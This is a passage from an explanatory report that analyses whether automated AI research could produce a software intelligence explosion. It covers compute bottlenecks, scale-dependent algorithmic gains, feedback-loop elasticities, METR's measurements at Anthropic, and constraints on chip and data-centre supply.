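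The formula also assumes that researchers can use any amount of extra thinking at once. Ho and Whitfill point out that even infinitely many copies of Alec Radford, who led OpenAI's early work on GPT models, could not make unlimited progress in five minutes, because they would still have to wait for experiments. A July 2026 report by Phil Trammell, summarised on Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page, makes the related argument that the progress of millions of automated researchers might depend on how well they could divide up their work and combine the results.

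### Epoch AI's case for a low ceiling

Epoch AI used this kind of reasoning against a software intelligence explosion in a post that Davidson quotes. It admitted that there was no good estimate of ρ for AI research, so it borrowed one from American manufacturing, where economists had found an elasticity of substitution of 0.7 between workers and equipment. That corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4. Epoch AI concluded that an explosion would end before AI software became ten times as efficient. Davidson could not tell where the tenfold figure came from, but he agreed that the formula would limit progress to about six times its present speed. Progress would then slow again as good ideas became harder to find. He had heard that estimates of ρ from the wider economy ranged from −1.2 to −0.15, which would put the limit between about 2 and 100 times the present speed.

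Davidson had several reasons for doubting that these estimates apply to AI research. Economists usually get them from data in which the ratio of workers to equipment varies by about a factor of two, whereas an intelligence explosion would multiply the amount of thinking by thousands or millions. This is a good reason to distrust a precise ceiling, but the true ceiling might be lower or higher than the formula implies.

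Davidson also notes that estimates over longer periods tend to find weaker bottlenecks. The economist Charles Jones suggested in 2003 that this is because firms eventually invent ways of working that suit their new mix of inputs. A factory that suddenly has twice as many workers may have nothing useful for the extra ones to do this year, but in ten years it might have reorganised production around them. Davidson thinks that fast AI researchers could reorganise their own work in days or weeks. This seems optimistic, since they might have to run a lot of experiments to find out which new ways of organising research are effective.

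One of his examples is a population of AIs large enough to do all the arithmetic of an experiment in their heads, so thinking could in principle replace compute completely. He admits that nobody could do this in practice. A more basic problem is that the AIs would themselves run on chips, and they would use far more compute to do the arithmetic in their heads than to run the experiment.

His argument about the quality of researchers is better. Manufacturing data show the effect of hiring more workers, but AI researchers could also become cleverer and think faster. Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo asked eight AI researchers how much faster progress would be if everyone at their company were as good as its best employee instead of its median one. The median answer was six times. If that is right, a ρ of −0.4 with equal weights must be wrong, because it limits the speedup from even unlimited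 superintelligence to less than six times. But the survey isn't much evidence, since it had only eight respondents and they were guessing about something none of them had seen.

Davidson puts more weight on his own sense of what unlimited thinking could achieve. AI researchers could have better ideas, design better experiments, run smaller ones, stop unpromising ones early and improve every part of the software. Most of these have no equivalent in a washing-machine factory. After discussing these improvements with AI researchers, he found a ceiling below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible, so he thinks ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0. He concedes that a sceptic could accept a low ceiling, and it is hard to see how he could answer one who did, since his estimate of ρ comes from his intuition about the ceiling.

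He also objects that the formula assumes the weakest part of the research process limits the whole. There may instead be several routes to better AI, such as learning from small experiments, improving the software that lets a model use tools, or having models produce better training data. Researchers would need only one route that didn't depend on large experiments. This is probably his best argument, because it doesn't depend on any particular value of ρ. But it requires at least one such route to produce large improvements, and nobody has achieved that with any of them without also using more compute.

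Davidson expects a shortage of compute to slow an explosion only slightly at first, while there is up to a thousand times as much thinking as people now supply, but perhaps greatly after that. The table suggests a larger early effect than he implies. With a thousand times as much thinking, progress is 32 times as fast if ρ is 0 and ten times as fast if ρ is −0.2.

Davidson puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion, despite compute bottlenecks, at 10 to 40 per cent. He defines an explosion here as at least a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute in less than a year with no new hardware. Effective compute counts efficiency gains as though they were extra chips, so doubling the efficiency of training doubles it. Ho's best guess, with wide uncertainty, is that AI software already becomes about ten times as efficient each year. Davidson's explosion would then fit at least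 five years of progress into less than one, or more than ten years of progress if the usual rate is threefold.

The two sides may not disagree much. Ho expects strong compute bottlenecks, yet he gives a similar event a 15 per cent chance, which is within Davidson's range. Both figures also exclude slower but still dramatic explosions. A thousandfold gain in one year would not count, although it would take three years at Ho's rate.

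### Whether the experiments have to be large

So far the argument has treated research compute as fixed, but researchers need chips mainly to run experiments. If a better algorithm halves the compute needed to train a model of a given ability, a company can run twice as many experiments with that kind of model. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* notes that better algorithms have made experiments and training runs more efficient in the past. If the same improvement also halves the compute needed to run an AI researcher, the company has twice as much of both inputs, and the formula gives twice as much research effort, whatever the value of ρ.

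*Modeling a constant-compute automated AI R&D process* explains that the production function describes how much research a company gets from its inputs in a single period. The function does not include the effect of this year's discoveries on next year's inputs, so even a low ceiling would not settle whether progress speeds up over time, because that depends on the whole feedback loop.

Sceptics can reply that the number of experiments matters less than their size. Suppose the only informative experiments are near-frontier ones, which use at least 1 per cent of the compute of the largest training run. If the company uses its better algorithms to train a more capable model with the same chips, each near-frontier experiment takes as much compute as before, so the company can't run more of them.

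Davidson has two answers. First, researchers might be able to extrapolate from experiments that use a smaller and smaller fraction of the company's compute. Second, over the previous ten years, the largest training runs had grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips. The number of possible near-frontier experiments must therefore have fallen, yet algorithmic progress did not slow. The second answer holds for the world as a whole but may not hold for each company, because a developer that spent a hundred times as much on its largest model might also have spent a hundred times as much on testing ideas for it.

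Henry Josephson, a research manager at the University of Chicago's Existential Risk Laboratory (XLab), replied to Davidson in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025), a guest post for Epoch AI. He argued that experiments called "small" now use more compute than they used to. Leading companies run medium-sized experiments on dozens or hundreds of Nvidia's H100 chips, which is far more compute than most researchers had a few years ago. He thinks these experiments probably show which ideas will work at large scale, so companies don't constantly need to run bigger ones.

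This explains how progress could continue with fewer near-frontier experiments, but it also supports Davidson's argument. A company whose stock of chips stopped growing would still have those hundreds of H100s. With the computing power needed to repeat its largest training run once, it could run a thousand experiments, each a thousandth the size of that run. If experiments of that size are informative enough, a fixed stock of chips could support a great deal of research.

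### Evidence from four companies

The only direct attempt to estimate how well thinking can replace compute in AI research produced two opposite results. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, each covering one company in one year.

Whitfill and Wu looked at how research compute per employee changed as compute became much cheaper relative to wages over the period. If compute can easily replace people, a company trying to keep costs down should buy so much more of it that compute's share of the research budget grows. If a company needs the two together, that share should shrink, because the company can buy enough compute for its staff with less money.

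In the simpler version, the elasticity of substitution was 2.58. When wages rose by 1 per cent relative to the price of compute, companies used about 2.58 per cent more research compute per employee. An elasticity that far above one means that labour and compute replace each other easily, so a fixed supply of compute would not put a ceiling on research output.

The other version counts near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute. Although each unit of compute became cheaper, the largest models grew so fast that the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. Companies kept paying for these experiments, which suggests that researchers could not easily do without them. The estimated elasticity was −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the lowest value the formula allows. At zero, companies need researchers and experiments in fixed proportions, like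 drivers and buses, and more thinking without more near-frontier experiments would not speed up progress.

The data can't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. The assumption is especially damaging to the second version because it makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant. It also puts training compute on both sides of the equation, divided by three on one side and as a control on the other. The equation accounts for 98 per cent of the variation, but much of that comes from having training compute on both sides.

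The other data are also weak. The headcounts include sales and office staff as well as researchers. Whitfill and Wu had reliable wage data for DeepMind up to 2023 and for OpenAI from 2016 to 2018, and pieced together the rest from job advertisements, salary websites and news reports. They also treated all researchers as equally good, so their results don't show what would happen if researchers became smarter.

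They tried several variations and reported that the results stayed qualitatively the same, though one was a partial exception. When they calculated the price of compute differently, the elasticity in the simpler version fell from 2.58 to 0.89, which is below one, but not clearly so. With equal weights, an elasticity of 0.89 would still allow progress to become more than 300 times as fast as today, so a small difference from one matters much less than the choice between the two versions.

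Whitfill and Wu give an argument for each version. The simpler version has better data, but if it were correct, adding training compute to the equation should not have changed the answer, and it did so completely. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive and say it is still unclear whether researchers need more experimental compute as training runs grow. That seems right, since the study shows that the size of experiments is the crucial question but gives little reason to choose either answer.

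### Gains that appear only at large scale

Other researchers have asked which past algorithmic improvements mattered most and whether they worked in small models. An earlier study had estimated that language-model training became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find the sources of this gain. They replaced the newer parts of a small modern transformer with older ones and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same performance. Most individual changes made less than a twofold difference. Together, the changes, including the move from an older design called the LSTM to the transformer, made the model 7.9 times as efficient, while multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7 times.

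The transformer's advantage grew with scale, however. When Gundlach and colleagues set a more demanding performance target, the gap between the two designs widened to 29-fold. They extended the trend to the compute used for leading models in 2023 and estimated that the move to the transformer had made training about 352 times as efficient. The other change that helped more at larger scale was Chinchilla scaling, a 2022 correction to how developers divide compute between a larger model and more training text. It contributed a further factor of 3.7, and everything else they included contributed only 2.6, for a combined gain of about 3,360-fold. Measured in doublings, the transformer and Chinchilla scaling accounted for 88 per cent of that gain.

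This affects what "algorithmic progress" means. A developer that adopted the transformer and then only built larger models would seem to be improving its algorithms every year, because its advantage over an LSTM would keep growing. Gundlach and colleagues give an example in which the same series of models improves by 63 per cent a year compared with LSTMs but doesn't improve compared with ordinary transformers. Ho concludes that earlier forecasters of an intelligence explosion credited researchers with gains that came from larger training runs. Those gains would stop if the stock of chips stopped growing and training runs could get no larger.

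Sanderson and colleagues, Josephson's team at XLab, had reached a similar conclusion a few months earlier. They distinguished improvements that help models of every size from scale-dependent ones, which help mainly large models. They classed as scale-dependent both the transformer and mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each token. From published results, they estimated that the transformer made training 20 to 50 times as efficient, and mixture-of-experts 7 to 11 times. Josephson guesses that scale-dependent improvements account for about 99 per cent of the total gain.

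XLab's own experiments support this only weakly. Two techniques that were supposed to need scale made training less efficient in a model with 50 million adjustable numbers, and only slightly less efficient in one with 110 million. Improvement with size was expected, but neither technique was shown to bring a gain. Three techniques whose gains were not supposed to depend on size made the smaller model 3.5 times as efficient but the larger one only 1.8 times. The paper also reports an efficiency gain below one for a technique called sparse attention, which is hard to explain because the larger model ended up making clearly smaller errors with it than without it.

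Gundlach and colleagues also worked with tiny models, of at most 29 million adjustable numbers. Ho criticizes them for extrapolating over about five orders of magnitude of compute to reach the size of full-scale models. They ran no experiments on improvements in data, which may account for much of software progress, and covered nothing after 2023. But the more one trusts their extrapolation, the less it supports the idea that a lack of compute would limit discovery. If experiments with tiny models can show that transformers improve faster with scale than LSTMs, then AI researchers could use equally small experiments to find the next design that improves faster. They would still need large training runs to get its full benefit.

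The history of the transformer supports this. According to the figures Sanderson and colleagues cite, training the original basic version took about 3 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations, and it did as well at translation as a rival that took over 20 times as many. Gundlach and colleagues assume about 4,000 times as much compute for a leading model in 2023. The Chinchilla correction is a better example for sceptics. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes suggests that it took years to appear partly because finding the mistake required a series of very large training runs. He adds that the mistake had made little difference until models became huge.

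Byrnes, who says he is not an expert on training language models, guesses that apart from these two changes, better learning algorithms have improved training efficiency less than tenfold since 2018. He checked this against nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2's performance and costs about $73 to train, roughly 600 times less than the some $43,000 it took to train GPT-2 in 2019. His rough breakdown of the saving is a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from making better use of the chips and 8 from better data. He chose these guesses to fit the total, but they show how training costs could fall this much without many new ideas about algorithms.

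If better data matter that much, the argument from scale is weaker, because AI researchers could improve the data without larger training runs. Ho allows that this might be enough for an explosion, as might a new design that scales much better than the transformer. He suspects that such improvements are hard to find, or people would have found them already. Byrnes agrees about language models, but he expects that a different kind of AI will eventually replace them and will need very little compute to reach human level. The history of language models would then be a poor guide to how much compute researchers need to develop that kind of AI.

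Both sides have used DeepSeek as an example. It had limited access to the best chips, yet it trained its V3 model in about 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta had used about 31 million hours on better chips to train a model that was no better. A shortage of compute evidently did not prevent large gains in efficiency. But Josephson points out that the techniques that helped DeepSeek most work best at large scale, and 2.8 million chip-hours is still a lot of compute.

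### Testing the question directly

Ho and Whitfill argued in November 2025 that theory and existing data could reveal little more and that experiments were needed. A company could give research teams randomly chosen amounts of compute and measure how much each team achieved. It could also test whether ideas that work in small training runs still work in larger ones. They accept that this would be difficult, since testing an idea at the largest scale costs as much as training a leading model.

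Nobody seems to have published such an experiment since. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues still listed one among the data they wanted, with randomly chosen amounts of both labour and compute. They also suggested cheaper substitutes. Companies could use AI agents instead of human researchers or, for even less money, ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice both. Theorists also continue to leave the question open. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) acknowledges that experimental compute could be a bottleneck but leaves it out of its model.

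Researchers have at least built the tools for the version with agents. *RSIGym* (2026) gives an AI agent a budget for creating data, training models and testing them, and stops it when the money runs out. A researcher can change the budget and keep everything else the same. *TasteVal* (2026) fixes the budget at 40 hours on a single H100 and tests how well an AI chooses experiments while a separate agent writes the code. Together, tests like these could show how much compute choosing better experiments saves.

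In the studies available so far, agents decided how much of their budget to use. In *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), runs that used more compute tended to get higher scores, even among runs by the same agent working on the same model. The correlation was 0.55 across 312 runs. But this doesn't show that extra compute caused the better scores, because an agent may keep working longer when its work is going well.

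*RSI Arena* (2026) compared ten agents that could each use up to 1,000 hours of chip time to train a model. The agents that used more time did not produce models that people liked better. Gemini 3.8 Flash used only 19 hours, and people preferred its model to those of two agents that had used about 1,000 hours each. Good judgment seems to have mattered more than compute among these agents. But they were working on a small scale, and a weak agent might use more compute because it keeps making mistakes.

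Pakhomov and colleagues measured how much compute agents waste. They built a simulated chip that replays recorded experiments, which let them run hundreds of tests with little compute. Agents spent only 52 per cent of their chip time on work that the answer required and 22 per cent on unnecessary work. The chips sat idle for the other 26 per cent. Telling the agents to hurry or to keep every chip busy did not solve the problem, but a program that combined better instructions with fixed rules removed over 80 per cent of the extra time. Better thinking can therefore save a lot of compute at present. But even an agent that wasted nothing would get less than twice as much useful work out of each chip. To go any faster, it would need experiments that use less compute or are better chosen.

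## How strong the self-improvement loop is today

An AI that uses its chips well finds better algorithms sooner, but self-improvement also depends on how much those algorithms improve the next AI. Cunningham and colleagues model both steps together and use published figures to estimate how close AI progress is to self-sustaining acceleration, where it would speed up with no growth in outside inputs.

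### The links in the loop

The model starts with algorithmic efficiency. When it rises, developers can train a more capable AI on the same chips, and that AI helps researchers find the next improvements. Existing algorithms can also directly make the search for new ones easier, by giving researchers better tools, or harder, because researchers have already found the easy ideas. Economists have found that the elasticity of this direct effect is well below one in older industries, from farming to semiconductors.

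To get the strength of a loop with several links, one multiplies the elasticities of its links. The total elasticity is the sum over all the loops:

total elasticity = direct link + (ability → improvements) × (efficiency → ability)

Progress accelerates on its own only if the total exceeds one. Suppose the direct link is 0.4 and a 1 per cent rise in efficiency raises ability by 0.5 per cent. If a 1 per cent rise in ability speeds up the search by 0.8 per cent, the total is 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.8. The growth rate then falls by 13 per cent each time efficiency doubles, so progress keeps slowing. If the same rise in ability speeds up the search by 1.5 per cent, the total is 0.4 + 1.5 × 0.5 = 1.15, and the growth rate rises by 11 per cent with each doubling.

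A bottleneck lowers one of the links. The last two rows of this table, which also use invented numbers, show how a shortage could make the second case fizzle.

| Case | Direct link | Ability → improvements | Efficiency → ability | Total | Change in growth rate per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak loop | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.80 | −13% |
| Strong loop | 0.4 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.15 | +11% |
| Strong loop, too few experiments | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.90 | −7% |
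| Strong loop, too little data | 0.4 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.85 | −10% |

The link from ability to improvements is weaker if the AI needs people for parts of the work, such as judging which ideas are worth pursuing, or if it lacks chips to run experiments or enough copies of itself. The link from improvements back to ability is weaker if data or training compute is scarce, because a better algorithm then adds less to what the finished model can do. In an extreme case that Cunningham and colleagues describe, new algorithms help only until they outgrow the available training compute. After that, ability stops rising however good the algorithms become.

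The elasticities can also change as the loop runs, so progress may accelerate for a while and then stop. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt, and expect AI to cause some because it will help with certain parts of model development more than others. Suppose training a model involves two steps that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only the second. Making that step ten times as efficient cuts total compute by 45 per cent, and further improvements to it can never bring the cut above 50 per cent. Some parts also have little room for improvement. For example, a program that already uses a chip at half its theoretical speed can become at most twice as fast.

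### Fifteen per cent needed, nine per cent observed

To apply the model to real AI development, Cunningham and colleagues measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that Epoch AI calculates from many tests. They need three numbers, the first of which is the return to research, meaning how much efficiency rises for a given rise in research effort. They estimate that efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, which gives a return of one. With a return of one, progress slows unless research effort doubles each time efficiency does.

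The second number is how much ability a gain in efficiency brings. Judging by how the index rises with training compute, doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points. Those 4.5 points must therefore roughly double effective research, or raise it by about 15 per cent per point.

The third number is how much each point currently raises engineers' productivity, and the evidence for it is thin. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster at all. In 2026, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, compounded. An average of 15 per cent a point would have required about a tenfold gain.

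By this calculation, the loop has a little over half the strength it needs. The fourfold figure is probably too high, since it comes from a survey of the company's own staff, and making engineers faster doesn't speed up the share of research that depends on chips. Correcting for either problem would lower the 9 per cent. But 9 per cent is an average over a period in which the return was rising. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

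The 15 per cent threshold is no more certain. It assumes that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, while Ho's more recent estimate, which covers all AI software, is a tenfold annual gain. If the tenfold figure is right and nothing else in the calculation changes, the threshold drops to about 7 per cent, which the loop has already passed. If the annual gain is 1.5-fold, as Gundlach and colleagues found for small models, the threshold is over 40 per cent. Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, who contributed to the paper, call the calibration "very loose" in a note for METR and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

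The loop seems to be getting stronger. Anthropic compared Claude's decisions about AI research with those of human researchers. Its 2025 models did better half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did better 64 per cent of the time in April 2026. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute going to its own coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. This growth suggests the agents have become much more useful, but it is also a large increase in research effort. If efficiency doesn't rise in proportion, the return to research has fallen.

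### Narrow and broad abilities

The loop needs only the abilities that help with AI research, which Cunningham and colleagues call narrow. The condition for self-sustaining acceleration does not include the abilities that matter to the rest of the economy, which they call broad. An AI could therefore get better at designing AI at an ever faster pace while remaining a mediocre lawyer or shop manager.

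They think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one, because a computer can quickly check much of the work involved. It might include most programming and a lot of mathematics. Broad abilities would lag if they depended on data that AI companies don't have. In the model, each further gain in efficiency would then add less to broad ability than the one before. If those additions shrank quickly enough, broad ability would not accelerate even while efficiency rose faster and faster.

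Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives that fits this picture. Nine in ten said that AI had made no difference to productivity or employment at their firm in the past three years. But the survey doesn't show whether AI lacks the ability to make a difference or firms have been slow to adopt what it can already do.

The narrow loop might also stall. AI agents could become very good at raising benchmark scores but still lack the judgment to find the next major idea. They would then improve the existing kind of model until little was left to improve. An AI that was only trying to raise its scores might instead discover a way to learn from very few examples, which would quickly lead to broad abilities.

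### What full automation would change

In a 2025 essay for Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson ask what would happen once AI could do all the work of AI research on a fixed stock of chips. They explain the answer with a toy model in which progress consists of writing papers. One AI writes one paper a month, and two papers double efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two AIs.

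If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If they take 3 and 4.5 papers, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months. Each doubling then takes a quarter less time than the one before, so the times add up to eight months, at which point the toy model reaches infinity. The workforce doubles each time in both cases, so progress speeds up if the work required less than doubles and slows down if it more than doubles.

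Eth and Davidson summarise the strength of the loop in one number, *r*, which is how many times AI software doubles when the total research done on it doubles. If *r* is above one, progress keeps accelerating. They cite an Epoch AI estimate of 1.4 for image recognition, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. The central estimates for other kinds of software run from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve a standard type of logic problem. These estimates count all researchers as equally good, and the one for image recognition measures the efficiency of training a system, not of running it. An *r* above one is therefore plausible but not established.

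This *r* is essentially the return to research that Cunningham and colleagues set at one. With full automation, doubling efficiency doubles the research workforce, so an *r* of 1.4 would be enough for an explosion. If today's loop has the strength implied by 9 per cent a point, doubling efficiency adds only about half to effective research. The figure that must exceed one for an explosion is then roughly 0.8 instead of 1.4, so the same *r* would not be enough. The two papers can therefore both be right, because only one of them describes a loop that still runs partly through people.

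Even if progress slowed after full automation, it might still feel like an explosion to anyone living through it. If *r* were 0.7 and the first doubling took a month, each later doubling would take 35 per cent longer than the last, yet software would improve about 30-fold in the first year. If *r* were 3, the first four doublings would take 30, 19, 12 and 7.6 days, and later ones would keep getting shorter.

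Karthik Tadepalli of GovAI objects to counting AI researchers this way. If output depended only on the total number of researchers, weighted by productivity, then enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford. Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* replaces the total with two quantities. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much it gets done on those tasks with a given amount of compute.

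Neither can make up for the other. If efficiency rises alone, the tasks that only people can do become the bottleneck. With the elasticity of substitution that Tadepalli uses, 0.61, unlimited AI labour on half of all tasks would make research about six times as productive, and on 90 per cent of tasks about 370 times. If capability rises alone, the AI can do more kinds of work, but the same chips run no more of it, so each task gets a thinner share. An explosion requires both returns to exceed one:

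efficiency return = *λη*/*β* > 1, and capability return = *λμ*/((1 − *σ*)*β*) > 1

When AI technology improves by 1 per cent, efficiency rises by *η* per cent and the share of tasks that only people can do falls by *μ* per cent. *σ* is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. *β* is larger the harder it is to find new ideas as technology advances, and *λ* is below one if researchers working in parallel duplicate each other's efforts. The slower of the two returns determines the overall pace.

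Tadepalli estimates the capability return at 3.45, based on how quickly the length of tasks AI can complete has grown. He estimates the efficiency return at only 1.07, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.45 to 2.52. When he drew the uncertain inputs at random many times, an explosion followed in 49 per cent of draws, and the efficiency return was the lower of the two in 80 per cent. Explosions occurred in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest.

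The 49 per cent figure mostly reflects how little anyone knows about one number. It also leaves out shortages of compute for training and for experiments, and either shortage could lower the odds. The figure describes where the process eventually leads, so it is consistent with the finding that the loop is too weak at present. The two papers face the same difficulty, because the threshold of Cunningham and colleagues also depends on the speed of efficiency progress, which determines whether it is 7 per cent or 40.

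### Measurements from inside the laboratories

AI companies have data that could narrow these ranges, and in 2026 they began to share some. The closest outside look is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

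The estimate comes mainly from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4, perhaps because the index had understated Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than other developers do.

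METR guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that the evaluators were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it, and saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. But outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Much of that evidence was also open to more than one interpretation. The tasks had clear answers, so the doubling mostly concerns narrow abilities.

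Anthropic had been more cautious in public. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the company said in August that AI had sped up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the same document, Anthropic's central estimate of the speedup was just below two, and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

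Another clue is how much code Anthropic's staff produce. In the second quarter of 2026, each contributor merged eight times as much code a day as in 2021 to 2024. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, used the standard Cobb–Douglas formula to estimate the effect on research. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and their other work is no faster, their output would be multiplied by 8^0.5, or about 2.8.

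That result hardly changes however easily coding and other work can substitute for each other. If substitution is hard, researchers with fast coding tools move their time to other work, so in one of Kwa's cases the tools must be about 23 times as fast as coding by hand to explain an eightfold rise in code, and output rises 2.75-fold. If substitution is easy, researchers spend most of their day coding, so a speed-up of about five times is enough to explain the same amount of code, and output rises 2.9-fold.

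The quality of the code matters more. AI may use more lines to do the same job, and in an earlier METR trial, developers with AI wrote roughly 1.8 times as many lines. Correcting for that, and for AI helping least with the most important code, would lower Kwa's estimate to about two. Researchers may also be writing programs they would not have bothered with before, or coding more because it has become fun. Kwa settles on about 2.5, although some of his colleagues at METR disagree with his assumptions.

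AI progress speeds up by less than researchers' output does, because it also depends on compute. Kwa uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt in which the speed of research is labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. With compute unchanged, researchers who get 2.8 times as much done make progress about 1.8 times as fast. METR's later assessment, 80 per cent of a doubling, also implies about 1.8 times, but both numbers are too rough for the match to mean much. Spread over the 16 index points, a speed-up of 1.8 times is less than 4 per cent a point, well short of the 15 per cent in the calibration. The recent trend is steeper than that average. Code output was 2.5 times its old level at the end of 2025, 5.8 times in the next quarter and eight times in the quarter after that, so by Kwa's formula more than half of the gain came in the last two quarters.

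In OpenAI's November figures, its agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at checking training runs but only 25 per cent of the time on complex inference code. Gaps like this produce growth spurts, with rapid gains where the agents are strong until the weak areas hold everything up. Agents are also expensive. Udinmwen reports that top researchers run up bills of as much as $23,000 a day for coding agents.

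All these measures count activity or test scores. In August, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush tried to count results instead. They looked at public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to see whether language models had raised the rate of discovery, as described in METR's *Notes*. Discoveries are closer than lines of code to the flow of improvements in the model. But AI companies keep many of their best algorithms secret, so public records could miss an acceleration where the loop would be strongest.

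### How progress can speed up without sustaining itself

A doubling in Anthropic's pace doesn't show that the loop can sustain itself, because that depends on what would happen if outside inputs stopped growing, and they are still growing. In the table's weak loop, which has a total elasticity of 0.8, if efficiency tripled in a year while chips and staff stayed the same, efficiency's growth rate would fall by about 20 per cent. But Kwa notes that compute is also tripling each year, which by Greenblatt's formula multiplies research effort by about 1.6. Together, these effects would raise the growth rate by nearly 30 per cent.

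A weak loop also amplifies growth that comes from outside. In this model, the long-run growth rate of efficiency equals the rate at which outside inputs add to the flow of improvements, divided by one minus the total elasticity. With the direct link alone, the divisor is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. When AI joins in and the total elasticity rises to 0.8, the divisor falls to 0.2, so efficiency grows three times as fast for the same growth in outside inputs. The growth rate rises towards that higher level while AI is taking over more of the research, then levels off. It would fall if outside inputs stopped growing.

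From inside a laboratory, the early stages of such a change would look much like the start of an intelligence explosion. METR's measurements cannot distinguish the two because Anthropic kept adding resources throughout. A company could learn more by giving one team each new model for a year while holding its chips and staff constant, and checking whether the team's rate of progress kept rising.

The distinction may matter little over the next few years if the inputs keep growing. Kwa considers a case in which compute grows eightfold in two years and AI makes each researcher 3.5 times as productive. AI's help would then only double the speed of research, but the extra compute would multiply it by another 2.5, making progress about five times as fast.

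## How fast chips, electricity and money can be added

In Kwa's case, most of the speed-up comes from new chips, which someone has to pay for, build and supply with electricity. AI can help with this, creating a second, slower loop in which AI earns money that buys the chips and power stations needed to train and run more AI. Cunningham and colleagues call this an economic feedback loop. It can operate within one company, whose revenue pays for more compute, or across an economy, where AI raises output and leaves more to invest. The loop doesn't need better algorithms, because extra compute alone can make the next model more capable.

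### From chip-making machines to power stations

Chipmakers print circuits on silicon with light, and only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, sells the machines that print the finest patterns. The factories that use these machines take years to build. TSMC started work on its first plant in Arizona in 2021 and reached volume production there at the end of 2024. Demand for AI chips can quickly exceed what existing factories can make, but a new factory may produce no chips for three years or more.

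AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor and supplies it with data. Huawei shows how much a shortage can matter. Epoch AI projects that in 2028 Nvidia will have 11 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei and will get nine times as much computing power from each gigabyte. Huawei would then produce about 1 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia. If it smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory, it would still reach only about 11 per cent. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* lists Western restrictions on sales of the best chip-making machines as China's first bottleneck. The second is software so unreliable and poorly documented that Chinese developers prefer Western chips when they can get them.

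Data centres can be built much faster than chip factories. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) tracks the construction of a site in Memphis, Tennessee, mainly through satellite images. SpaceXAI, owned by Elon Musk's SpaceX, began clearing the land at the end of February 2025. Less than eight months later the site had 239 megawatts of power available for computing equipment, and by mid-June 2026 it had 946. The company had earlier filled a disused appliance factory with 100,000 processors in 122 days, according to Data Centre Magazine's *Top 10*. Few builders are this quick. At Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, buildings took about two years on average to go from the start of shell construction to roughly full operation, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026).

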